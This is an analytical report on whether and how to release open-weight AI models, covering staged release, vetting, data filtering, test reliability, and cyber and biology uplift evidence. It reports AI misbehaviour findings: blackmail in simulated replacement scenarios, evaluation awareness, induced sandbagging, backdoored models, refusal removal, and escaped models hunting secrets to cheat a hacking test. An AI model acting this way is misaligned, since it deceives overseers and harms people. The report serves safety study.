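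These discoveries complicate the case for vetting, because researchers made them using weights they could get without the developer's approval. But they also gave attackers instructions for removing refusals. If vetted researchers tested the model first, the developer could at least learn of such a method before publishing the weights. The developer would also need to keep the weights secure during the trial, because a single leaked copy would amount to a release.

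During monitored public use, a larger group of users will try things that testers didn't think of, and the developer can look for patterns of misuse. But people planning a serious attack have good reason to avoid a monitored service, especially if they expect the weights to be released in a month or two. A trial with no sign of serious misuse is therefore weak evidence that the published model will be safe. Monitored trials are more useful for finding common abuses, such as fraud, and faults that affect ordinary users.

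### Making a dangerous model safer to publish

Waiting is more useful if the developer can change the model as well as study it. Thinking Machines suspects that some dangerous abilities depend on specialised knowledge that a developer could leave out of the training data. Much of biology rests on findings and laboratory procedures that a model learns from particular documents and could not work out by itself. In early experiments, models trained without documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons did worse on tests of harmful ability but kept their unrelated skills.

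Amodei also mentions recent work by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on "modular training strategies", which may make open-weight models safer. If either approach succeeds, a model that fails a test could still be opened later.

Evidence for filtering training data is still limited, and OpenAI's partial removal of biology data for gpt-oss had no visible effect. A more thorough filter might do better, but Thinking Machines acknowledges that a capable model might work out what the filter removed. Someone could also fine-tune the model on the missing documents or let it look them up on the web.

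### The tiers in *Beyond the Binary*

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, who work outside the industry at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, propose a similar system in *Beyond the Binary*. They wrote the report in July 2025, shortly before OpenAI published gpt-oss. Under their proposal, the better a developer can demonstrate that a model is safe, the more openly the developer could release it.

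Most models would remain open to everyone. If a model exceeded a defined danger threshold but had clear scientific value, the developer could let credentialed researchers download it. This would follow the example of medical databases such as UK Biobank, which checks who is applying and requires them to keep the data secure. A developer could also offer a "sandbox", in which researchers work with a model but never receive its weights. If no arrangement were safe enough, the developer would not release the model at all.

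*Beyond the Binary* doesn't number these tiers or set the thresholds. It would leave that largely to public AI safety institutes and experts in fields such as chemical weapons, whereas Thinking Machines would apparently judge its own evidence. In *Beyond the Binary*, a model's tier depends mainly on its danger, although new technology for tracing or protecting models could later justify wider access. Thinking Machines, by contrast, expects to keep reconsidering the same model as defences improve.

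Both proposals make openness depend on evidence, but *Beyond the Binary* is firmer about what to do when the evidence is missing. Özcan and colleagues would open a model only if there were credible evidence that people could manage its risks. Thinking Machines does not settle how uncertainty should affect its decisions. The handling of uncertainty could matter more than anything else in either proposal, because tests for a new kind of danger are likely to be inconclusive.

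Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may never be safe to open, which would leave most of the world without them. They regard this as a natural consequence of taking the risks seriously. They also suggest that developers who believe in openness could help people adopt existing open-weight models instead of publishing ever more powerful ones. That would help a school or a small business, but it would do little for anyone who fears what a few companies will do with the stronger models they keep.

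### When a stage becomes permanent

Supporters of open release have reason to worry that a temporary restriction will last. OpenAI eventually published GPT-2 in full, but its decision to hold the model back was an early sign of its retreat from fully open releases, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). OpenAI did not publish the weights of another large language model until gpt-oss, almost six years later. Commercial reasons probably contributed, and they would tempt any developer that releases in stages to keep its models closed. Axios also notes that later Thinking Machines models may not be open.

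Thinking Machines could ease this worry by defining when it would move to the next stage and when it would stop, but it hasn't yet done so. It lists as open questions what evidence would justify moving forward, what changes in a model's abilities or accessibility should halt the process, and how to measure whether society is ready. It promises a more detailed framework as it learns from Inkling and later models.

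Until these questions have answers, the plan is hard to criticise, and a developer can easily interpret it to suit itself. It could publish a worrying model by arguing that defences had improved, or keep a harmless one closed by arguing that they hadn't. A developer could make this harder by announcing, before the first stage begins, which test results would delay publication and a date by which it will either publish the weights or explain why not. The date would reassure people who fear permanent closure, but it should not oblige the developer to publish a model that had failed the tests.

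### Who gets in early

Vetting also creates a group of insiders. A security company that can use a strong model months before its rivals may protect its customers better and take customers from those rivals. Large, well-connected organisations are the easiest to vet, while the small hospitals that most need help may never hear of the programme.

Governments can also influence the choice. According to the German broadcaster DW, when the Trump administration began to relax its restrictions on Mythos 5 in June, it first allowed access to a small group of American cybersecurity firms, while foreign companies had to wait. The June restrictions raised concerns that even short delays could leave British companies more exposed to AI-enabled attacks, Kahn reports.

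Publishing the weights avoids this favouritism because everyone gets them at once, including attackers. Defenders can get a head start only if somebody decides who counts as a defender. The developer can make that choice fairer by publishing its criteria, admitting foreign applicants and including organisations that maintain widely used software. Repairs to that software also protect people who never get access to the model, so early access can benefit many more people than those who receive it.

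### When a rival publishes first

One developer's caution may achieve little if another publishes an equally dangerous model. In 2025 Anthropic judged that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might pose a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Özcan and colleagues point out that by July, DeepSeek's open-weight R1 was scoring higher than Opus 4 on a general index of ability. They acknowledge that this index doesn't match Anthropic's tests for dangerous abilities, so the comparison doesn't establish that R1 was equally dangerous, though it does show how little one company's caution can guarantee.

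A developer partway through a staged release would gain less from keeping its model closed once a comparable model appeared. A developer that expected this might rush or skip stages. Compulsory tests are meant to remove that pressure by binding every developer, but they would bind developers only where the law applied, which is why Amodei wants China to take part.

Some stages would still have been worth the delay, because defenders with early access to one model would be better prepared for the next, even if it came from a company that did no testing. If they repaired a flaw in a web browser, it would stay repaired whichever model an attacker used. However, the lessons a developer learns from watching its own users may not apply to a rival's model.

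## What a passed review does and does not show

Mandatory tests and staged release both depend on people reading a review's results correctly. A careful review can show what a model did on particular tests after a stated amount of effort. For gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned dangerous versions and usually gave them 12 attempts at each hacking challenge. Anyone who doubts the scores can download the weights, try harder and see how far the scores rise.

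A review can also show how a model compares with others, if the reviewer names them. Meta tested the first Muse Spark alongside GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Attempts to get forbidden help with cyberattacks succeeded 9.0% of the time against Muse Spark and between 31.7% and 59.0% against the others. But Muse Spark did badly on privacy. In a test with invented users, it revealed 78.3% of their personal details at least once in a task where those details didn't belong, while GPT-5.4 revealed 5.1%.

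Reviews also find flaws while the developer can still fix them. Meta put Muse Spark in charge of email at a simulated company, in scenarios where doing harm was the only way for the model to keep its goal or avoid replacement. It took a harmful action, such as blackmail, in 47.7% of them, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Meta explained that its assistant didn't yet work as an autonomous agent and that it was trying to reduce the behaviour before any such use. That is a reasonable answer for a service whose owner decides which tools the model gets. But someone who downloads a model can connect it to an email account the same day, so a review for open release has to treat a finding like this as a present danger. (Meta's result is for the April model, and later training may have changed the behaviour before Meta published the weights of version 1.2.)

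### Testers may not find everything

When a model fails a dangerous task, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have missed a way to bring it out. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) attacked their own models as hard as they could and still described the result as a lower bound on the worst possible behaviour.

Even the number of attempts makes a large difference. In an invented example, a model has a 2% chance of completing a hacking task each time it tries. A reviewer who allows 12 attempts has a chance of 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%, of seeing it succeed at least once. An attacker who makes 100 attempts has a chance of about 87%. If somebody then writes better software for running the model, and the chance per attempt rises to 4%, 12 attempts are enough to succeed 39% of the time. The published file is the same throughout. (The calculation assumes that the attempts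 are independent and that the attacker can tell when one has worked.)

Casper and colleagues point out that fine-tuning on a few examples and giving a model more time to reason have both raised models well above their advertised abilities. They also complain that research on tampering has concentrated on fine-tuning, so researchers know much less about what abilities other changes, such as merging or compressing a model, can bring out. Fine-tuning alone has so many settings that no reviewer could try every combination, and nobody yet knows which few attacks could represent the rest.

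A developer's own attacks can also be too weak. Researchers who invent tamper-resistant safeguards often report that the safeguards survive fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues found that when other teams attacked such safeguards, the best lasted for several hundred training steps. One step usually covers several examples, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, which makes these claims harder to judge.

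Test scores can also overstate how much biology a model knows. WMDP-Bio is a widely used multiple-choice test of biology knowledge that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. With four options per question, guessing should score 25%, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. They therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone.

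The best reply to the lower-bound problem is that a reviewer only needs to try about as hard as the attackers of concern, even if that misses the model's true maximum, as long as the developer publishes the model only when the result falls well below the danger threshold. Extra training in hacking barely improved gpt-oss, which is some evidence of a ceiling on its ability. But the margin also has to allow for future tools. If better tools added 10 points a year to an unchanged model's score, a developer who wanted the judgement to hold for two years would need a model that scored at least 20 points below the threshold.

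Few developers have reported testing their models against even the obvious attack, adversarial fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded model families released between January and October 2025. Six mentioned choosing or filtering training data for safety, but none mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or ways of tracing copies. Only OpenAI reported adversarial fine-tuning before release, for gpt-oss. They describe gpt-oss as the only frontier open-weight model known to have had such a test.

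That was out of date within months of the paper's journal publication in March 2026, because Thinking Machines ran such a test on Inkling before releasing it that July. Still, RAND's survey of 37 model families, which runs to April 2026, gives a picture of the industry similar to the paper's. Meta's release post for Muse Spark Open doesn't mention such a test, though Casper and colleagues warn that a developer may run tests without reporting them.

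### Models that recognise a test

In May 2026, Apollo Research reported on its *Scheming research* page that Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness (identifying a situation as a test) that the organisation had observed. According to Meta, Muse Spark often described Apollo's scenarios as alignment tests, sometimes named Apollo, and reasoned that it should behave well because it was in a safety evaluation. A model that behaves well for that reason may behave differently with real users.

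Meta looked for the same problem in its own tests. It compared answers in which the model's written reasoning mentioned a possible test with those in which it didn't. The detailed analysis covers ten alignment evaluations, although the report's summary says 20. The difference was statistically significant in three, and in all three the model did better when it mentioned a possible test. It correctly declined to answer impossible questions 82% of the time, compared with 57% otherwise, and invented details about missing images 14% of the time, compared with 32%. The third difference was small. Meta cautions that something else could explain these gaps. For instance, an obviously artificial question might be easier both to answer well and to recognise as a test.

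The model's output expressed suspicion of the test in 17.6% of cases on published benchmarks and 1.0% on Meta's unpublished evaluations. Its training data may have included material about the published benchmarks, or the unpublished evaluations may have been more realistic. Either way, a reviewer has good reason to keep some tests secret.

Meta found little awareness of being tested in the tests of dangerous ability, which mattered most for the release decision. Suspicion never exceeded 2.1% on any of the chemistry and biology tests. Meta then tried to provoke the model into deliberately underperforming (sandbagging) by telling it that earlier versions had been terminated for showing too much expertise. Its chemistry and biology scores fell by an average of 3.6 percentage points, and its general knowledge scores didn't fall. The drop was statistically significant on only two of the six sets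 of questions. When testers directly instructed the model to underperform, its scores fell by about 32 points. An automated monitor that read its reasoning caught more than 90% of these cases, with a false alarm rate below 5%.

Muse Spark could hide its abilities, did so slightly under pressure, and was bad at concealing that it was doing so. Meta also compared the model's scores with the trend for other models and saw nothing suspicious, but it concedes that a sufficiently sophisticated model could adjust its answers to look credible. Apollo Research (2026) expects the problem to get worse, because evaluators mainly read a model's reasoning to detect whether it is aware of being tested, and more capable models will probably be better at concealing that awareness.

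*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), a talk by an Apollo researcher, gave stronger evidence than Meta's comparison that awareness of a test affects a model's behaviour. Reducing a model's awareness of the test increased its covert harmful behaviour, and adding awareness decreased it. Because these experiments changed awareness directly, it is less likely that something else caused the difference.

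Reviewers of open-weight models can partly overcome test awareness by fine-tuning the model, which they do anyway. Training that rewards correct answers counteracts a model's holding back, and O'Brien and colleagues cite several studies in which a small number of examples brought out hidden abilities. Fine-tuning is less useful for finding out how a model behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it, because the training changes the behaviour the reviewer wants to observe. Test awareness is therefore a smaller problem for judging what a criminal could do with a model than for judging what the model might do by itself.

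### The file people run may not be the one reviewers tested

A review covers one file, or a few altered versions of it, but people often run versions that weren't reviewed. According to Help Net Security, the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a credential-stealing backdoor in an Alibaba model using only a public dataset and a rented chip. Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted another kind of backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters.

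Most alterations are less sinister, but they can still make a review's findings obsolete. Joint guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA warns that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections without reducing its performance. A company that checks only whether the model still does its job won't notice that the protections are weaker.

Microsoft and NVIDIA advise businesses to check signatures and to record the integrity of any unsigned file as an unresolved risk. After installation, a business should watch for newly reported vulnerabilities and keep filters that it can update faster than anyone could retrain the model.

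The publisher's name doesn't always reveal a model's origins. Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* examines Nvidia's Nemotron models. According to public documentation, some of them were built on weights that Alibaba trained. A customer who relied on a review of Nvidia's training alone would miss anything the model inherited from Alibaba's.

Better tools for tracing models would help, but they are immature. Casper and colleagues describe three kinds:

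- **Watermarks** are identifying marks in a model's weights or behaviour. Compressing or fine-tuning the model can make current ones undetectable.
- **Heritage inference** works out which models descend from which by comparing them. Mapping the whole of Hugging Face this way would take millions of comparisons.
- **Proof of training** would let a developer prove how it trained a model, for example that it had left out certain data. The cryptography is still far too expensive for large models.

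Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) identifies several properties of backdoored language models that could be used to build a practical scanner. A reliable scanner would be useful to sites that host thousands of altered copies of models, because nobody can review each copy by hand.

A review of the original model is still useful. A business that checks the signature gets the file that reviewers tested, and reviewers who include malicious fine-tuning have already considered some of the worst alterations. The people most at risk are those who download an unfamiliar copy because it is smaller, refuses fewer requests, or came first in the search results.

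### Many small steps

A developer can follow the marginal-risk rule for every release and still contribute to a large increase in danger. The invented series of releases below uses a test of dangerous ability scored out of 100. The best downloadable model starts at 40, and each developer withholds a model only if it scores more than 5 points above the best downloadable one.

| Release | Score | Points above the best downloadable model | Points above the starting level |
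|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 48 | 4 | 8 |
| C | 52 | 4 | 12 |
| D | 56 | 4 | 16 |
| E | 60 | 4 | 20 |
| F | 64 | 4 | 24 |

Every release passes, but downloadable models end up 24 points more dangerous. A single release that went from 40 to 64 would have failed by a wide margin. The rule also rewards developers for splitting a large advance into smaller releases. For example, a company that had a model scoring 48 at the start could publish a weaker version scoring 44, then release the full model.

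The steps may not do equal harm. If novices could complete some hazardous task only with a model that scored at least 58, release E would cause most of the harm, even though it raised the score by no more than release A did.

Supporters of the rule can reply that the developer of F can't take back the first five models, so withholding F would still leave attackers with E. Defences may also have improved. If the series took three years, and during that time DNA suppliers began screening orders and companies patched their software, a model scoring 64 at the end might do less harm than one scoring 50 would have done at the start.

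A regulator or a group of developers could limit the drift by fixing the baseline at a certain date. With a limit of 15 points above that baseline, releases A to C would pass and D would not. But the limit would achieve little if a developer who hadn't agreed to it published a model scoring 64, because the others would then be withholding models weaker than one already available. Developers also haven't agreed on a level at which to stop. Tse and colleagues observe that nobody has yet set risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models. Until somebody does, reviewers could at least publish the running total next to the marginal figure, so that whoever has to approve the next release can see how much the small steps add up to.

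### Whether safeguards can last

All these problems would matter less if a developer could build a safeguard that outsiders couldn't remove. Outsiders can undo refusal training because it leaves the dangerous knowledge in the weights. O'Brien and colleagues, who work mainly at the nonprofit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tried to keep that knowledge out of the weights from the start.

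The researchers trained several models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words and fragments of words). One model got all the data, and the others got filtered versions. The filter used key terms taken from about 24,000 documents on biology that could be misused. The strict version removed every document containing two or more of the terms, or 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version used a small classifier in the final stage to keep harmless documents that would otherwise have been removed. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

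The filtered models kept their general knowledge, and on one form of the biology test they did no better than chance. The team then fine-tuned them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The attack took 10,000 training steps and about 17 hours on two data-centre chips. The filtered models' resistance was substantial throughout, more than ten times that of the best earlier safeguards.

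The contrast with those earlier safeguards was clearest when fine-tuning wasn't intended as an attack. One of them, circuit breaking, trains a finished model to disrupt its own processing of harmful material. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly made it ineffective. The same fine-tuning didn't restore the filtered models' missing knowledge, presumably because they had never learned it.

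However, the filtered models still answered questions about dangerous subjects well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this until the researchers also fine-tuned the model, and no combination of defences withstood both attacks together. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the danger is limited, since a person who can find the right passage could read it without a model. That depends on whether a model that knows the subject is much better at finding and using such passages, as human experts are. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models, and without one, it is hard to tell how much protection filtering provides.

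Two other approaches gave disappointing results. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the biology documents with false information, then trained models on the result. This often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions. Other teams that filtered out toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which a model can learn from only a few documents, but fails for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime.

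O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that seventeen hours of training on two chips is not much of an obstacle. They put more hope in the difficulty of getting good training data. The harmless dataset and test questions for their experiment cost more than $200,000 to create, and a dangerous dataset might be harder to assemble. That would stop most individuals, but it would take only one well-funded group to restore the model and share it.

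Results from small models also may not carry over to large ones. OpenAI's partial filter had no visible effect on gpt-oss, and Casper and colleagues conclude that how well filtering works may depend on how a developer does it. Outsiders can seldom work out why a filter failed, because developers rarely disclose how much data they removed.

The work on modular training that Amodei mentioned in July addresses a different drawback of filtering. A developer that wants to offer virology to vetted laboratories but leave it out of the public version would normally have to train two models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) get both from one training run in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, a paper from AE Studio and Anthropic. They add small modules to the network, one for each sensitive subject. Training on a virology paper always adjusts the virology module but adjusts the rest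 of the network only some of the time. Much of what the model learns about virology therefore ends up in that module, which the developer can delete before publishing the weights.

The method was tested on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. A single run gave nearly the same results as five separately filtered models. The method did better than filtering when labels were missing, as they would be in practice. With only half the data labelled, the modular model with its modules removed performed as well on the sensitive subjects as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training, compared with 85% for filtering. A lower figure means less sensitive knowledge remains. Neither figure is close to zero, partly because much of a small model's score on any subject comes from its general command of language. The gap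 between removed and retained subjects widened as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

For open release, the attack is the weakest part of the evidence. Roland and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge with about half a million tokens, roughly one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used, and they expect a more determined attacker to recover some of it. Muse Spark Open also has about 160 times as many parameters as their largest model, and they don't know how later training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, would affect the separation. A reviewer would have to attack the stripped file as hard as any other. If the file withstood the attack, the developer would have a new way to stage the release, by publishing the model without a module and adding the module once defences had improved.

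Some dangerous knowledge may be impossible to separate from useful knowledge. Virology is a fairly distinct subject, and most people who download a model would not notice its removal. Cybersecurity is harder to remove, because finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding one to break in. Casper and colleagues list this among the open problems for filtering, and Roland and colleagues accept that there may be no method that removes a dangerous ability while keeping a useful one that overlaps heavily with it.

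## Whether published weights help attackers more than defenders

Publishing a model that is skilled at finding software flaws helps both attackers and defenders. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports that Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international, said open-weight models carry "more risk by definition". Attackers do gain from a model that nobody can monitor or withdraw, but only evidence can show whether they gain more than defenders. The answer may differ between software, which people can repair in days, and disease, where a vaccine can take years.

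### What decides the balance in cybersecurity

An attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. Defenders have more to do. Somebody has to find the flaw, check it and report it, then the software's maintainers have to write a patch, and every user has to install it. A model that makes flaws easy to find helps both sides with the first step, but defenders benefit more than attackers only if they can also speed up the later steps.

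Attackers can also learn from a patch by comparing the old code with the new to find the flaw. In an invented example, users install a patch either 30 or 7 days after its release, and an attacker needs either 14 days or half a day to turn it into an exploit. The table shows how long the attacker can use the exploit in each case.

| | Attacker needs 14 days | Attacker needs half a day |
|---|---|---|
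| Users install after 30 days | 16 days | 29.5 days |
| Users install after 7 days | None | 6.5 days |

Installing within a week protects users completely from the slower attacker but leaves them exposed to the faster one for most of that week.

Zuckerberg counts on defenders having more computing power than attackers, which matters because whoever runs more searches tends to find more flaws. A large company can outspend most criminals on its own products, but the volunteers who maintain much of the world's free software usually can't. Criminals also don't always pay for computing. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an extortion gang that stole a victim's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A provider can cancel a stolen key, but it can't cut off a gang that runs downloaded weights on rented or hijacked machines.

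### What Claude Mythos Preview found

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders in April 2026 because of what the model had done in tests. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw the model found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash machines over a network, and nobody had noticed it for 27 years. The search took about a thousand runs, cost under $20,000 and turned up several dozen other findings.

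Mythos Preview was also far better than earlier Claude models at writing exploits. In several hundred attempts, Claude Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when the team repeated the experiment, although the test version of Firefox lacked some of the real browser's defences. The team also gave Mythos Preview 100 known Linux flaws. It picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. One exploit took half a day and cost under $1,000, whereas such work used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit overnight and had a working one the next morning.

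Repairs have gone much more slowly. Anthropic (2026) keeps a running count of the flaws that Mythos Preview and other Claude models have found in open-source software. These were the figures on 2 November:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid in that review | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
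| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. The share of real flaws patched is probably somewhat higher, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports without an outside check and some of those may be false alarms. But a patch protects users only after they install it.

Anthropic attributes the backlog in reporting to the time people need to check each finding. Maintainers are short of time too. Anthropic wrote in its May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly so that they could design patches. It also wrote that serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch. That average is probably too low, because it presumably leaves out flaws that had not yet been patched.

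Companies repairing their own code have moved faster. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The same model might therefore help defenders more than attackers when a paid security team maintains the software, as with a browser, but help attackers more when two volunteers maintain it.

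Outside critics doubt parts of Anthropic's account. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found that, of the flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%. He also found that Anthropic's summary counted 421 patched flaws, while its detailed ledger listed 202. If many of the flaws are minor, the backlog is less dangerous than it looks, but the model has also achieved less.

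In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models do, and objects that Anthropic withholds the details. If he is right, keeping this one model closed protects people less than Anthropic supposes, because attackers can already find the same flaws with other tools. But his claim is about finding flaws, and the biggest improvement Carlini and colleagues measured was in exploiting them.

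The Mythos figures are good evidence that models can find flaws much faster than people repair them. Publishing the weights of an equally capable model in April would have let attackers search for thousands of flaws that nobody had fixed. The figures can't show how many attackers would have tried or how much harm they would have done, because Anthropic didn't release the model to the public.

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more in the long run. They compare these models to fuzzers, tools that feed a program millions of random inputs to see whether it crashes. People once worried that fuzzers would help attackers, and they did, but fuzzers are now an important part of defence. In the short run, the researchers think attackers could gain more if laboratories release such models carelessly. That is a reason to delay publication, though it gets weaker as repairs catch up, which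 they had not done by November.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a blog post from the summer of 2026, makes a case against early restrictions even if open-weight models help criminals break into computers. The post predicts that, because hacking causes visible damage, governments would ban open-weight models long before hacking brought down the internet. A ban couldn't remove the copies that criminals already had, but patches would still work against those criminals. Responding late to hacking would therefore be much more useful than responding late to many other harms.

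The post also relies on open-weight models staying about six months behind closed ones, which would give defenders time to prepare. By December 2026 the lag was only about three months on Raschka's index. If the average repair takes longer than the lag, many flaws will still be unfixed when the defenders' head start ends.

### How Hugging Face used an open model

Supporters of open release cite Hugging Face's defence against the escaped OpenAI models in July 2026. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder entered its systems through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and moved between several internal clusters over a weekend. The company's AI-assisted monitoring detected the attack. To reconstruct it, Hugging Face had AI agents analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of days.

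Hugging Face first tried to investigate the attack with closed models, which meant sending them large numbers of real attack commands. The providers' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. Fortune (2026) identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work. Hugging Face then switched to the open-weight GLM 5.2, which it ran on its own machines. This also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials mentioned in it, inside the company.

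The incident supports the claim that defenders sometimes need a capable model whose refusals they control. Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose and vet one before they need it. GLM 5.2 has 744 billion parameters, according to Forkast, so a small organisation would have to arrange the hardware in advance, though Meta has run a slightly larger model on two linked desktop computers. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that David Sacks described a similar problem with repairs, writing that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to work on.

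Hugging Face's experience is much weaker evidence that publishing ever stronger models favours defenders. It benefited from GLM 5.2, which had been available since June, and didn't need a more capable model. Closed providers could also relax their refusals for people they have vetted. Anthropic had begun such a programme for security professionals by May, and Hugging Face itself wrote that its experience was no argument against safety measures on hosted models. Vetted access would have solved the refusals, but Hugging Face would still have had to send the log outside the company.

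The incident also isn't evidence of what criminals do with downloaded models, because the intruders were closed models. OpenAI says they were searching Hugging Face for secret information that would help them cheat on a test of hacking ability.

### One successful attack and years of defence

Amodei worries about giving attackers and defenders the same model because a vaccine takes years to reach people, whereas a million computers can download a software patch in a day. An attacker could fail many times and need to succeed only once, because a contagious virus would then spread without further help.

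A model that helps attackers and defenders equally with research could still benefit attackers more. In an invented example, an attack needs 12 months of design and 6 months of laboratory work, while a vaccine needs 12 months of design and 48 months of trials and manufacturing. If a model cuts design to 2 months for both, the attack takes 8 months instead of 18 (56% less), and the vaccine takes 50 months instead of 60 (17% less). Models that sped up trials and manufacturing would narrow the difference, but those stages depend heavily on factories, regulators and waiting to see how patients respond.

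Sceptics reply that design isn't the main obstacle for an attacker. Someone trying to make a biological weapon also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, such as keeping cells alive and recognising when an experiment has gone wrong. A chatbot can describe these skills but can't practise them for the user.

The historical record gives the sceptics some support. Astral Codex Ten observes that the median non-state incident on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorist attacks killed no one, and that classic agents such as anthrax and ricin don't scale up well. According to the post, AI will probably make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so a small attack would alert governments before a catastrophic one was possible.

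A median reveals little about the rare attack that matters most here, though. The post also raises the best objection to its own argument, which is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI improves so fast, that there might be no attempt while an attack would still be small. Its author thinks AI would more likely make attacks both more frequent and deadlier. If the objection is right, developers can't count on a small attack to warn them before they decide what to publish.

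### The trial with 153 novices

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). Nobody knew whether such a model could help a beginner in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomised trial of that question to date.

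Researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI models, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off. Everyone first received four hours of training in using such models. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had goals but no instructions, and the people judging the results didn't know who had used AI.

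The tasks used safe substitutes to represent the main steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a type of virus used in gene therapy. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). That difference is far too small to show that either group did better.

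The group with AI looked somewhat better on partial measures. In cell culture, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without AI, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. More of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

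The models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents, and novices may not have known enough to spot the mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like. These findings support the view that a lack of practical skill limits beginners more than a lack of access to information.

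But the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group to finish the core sequence, but so few people finished that the trial lost most of its statistical power. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Some of the work was also easier than it would be for an attacker, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and let participants do the tasks separately. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

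The models in the trial are also now old. Participants began with Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and got GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when those came out in August 2025. Later models may make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences, and their users have had more practice. Anthropic said with confidence that its 2025 models fell below the level at which they could help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but it no longer says this with confidence about its newest models. Open-weight models usually trail closed ones by months, so the strongest open-weight models have probably overtaken those in the trial.

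The trial of biosecurity questions Zhang describes found a much larger effect, but its participants worked only at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave written questions to ten people without a scientific background over two months, and longer programming tasks to 47 people with technical training. Such studies measure how well a model helps someone plan or analyse an experiment, but not whether that person could carry it out, which most of Hong and colleagues' participants failed to do.

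### What a provider can see, and what nobody can

A trial of beginners also leaves out people who already have a laboratory. Anthropic found several such people when it examined use of Claude, and its September 2026 report on misuse describes five cases in biology.

In May, a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application about chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause severe pain for months. The project would change how the virus spreads and evades the immune system, and the applicants intended to do the work at a military research institute. The blocked request led Anthropic to a platform through which dozens of life scientists used Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it. If Claude would refuse a request, the platform sent it to a competitor's model instead. Anthropic banned the accounts and told the authorities, but the operator was back within days.

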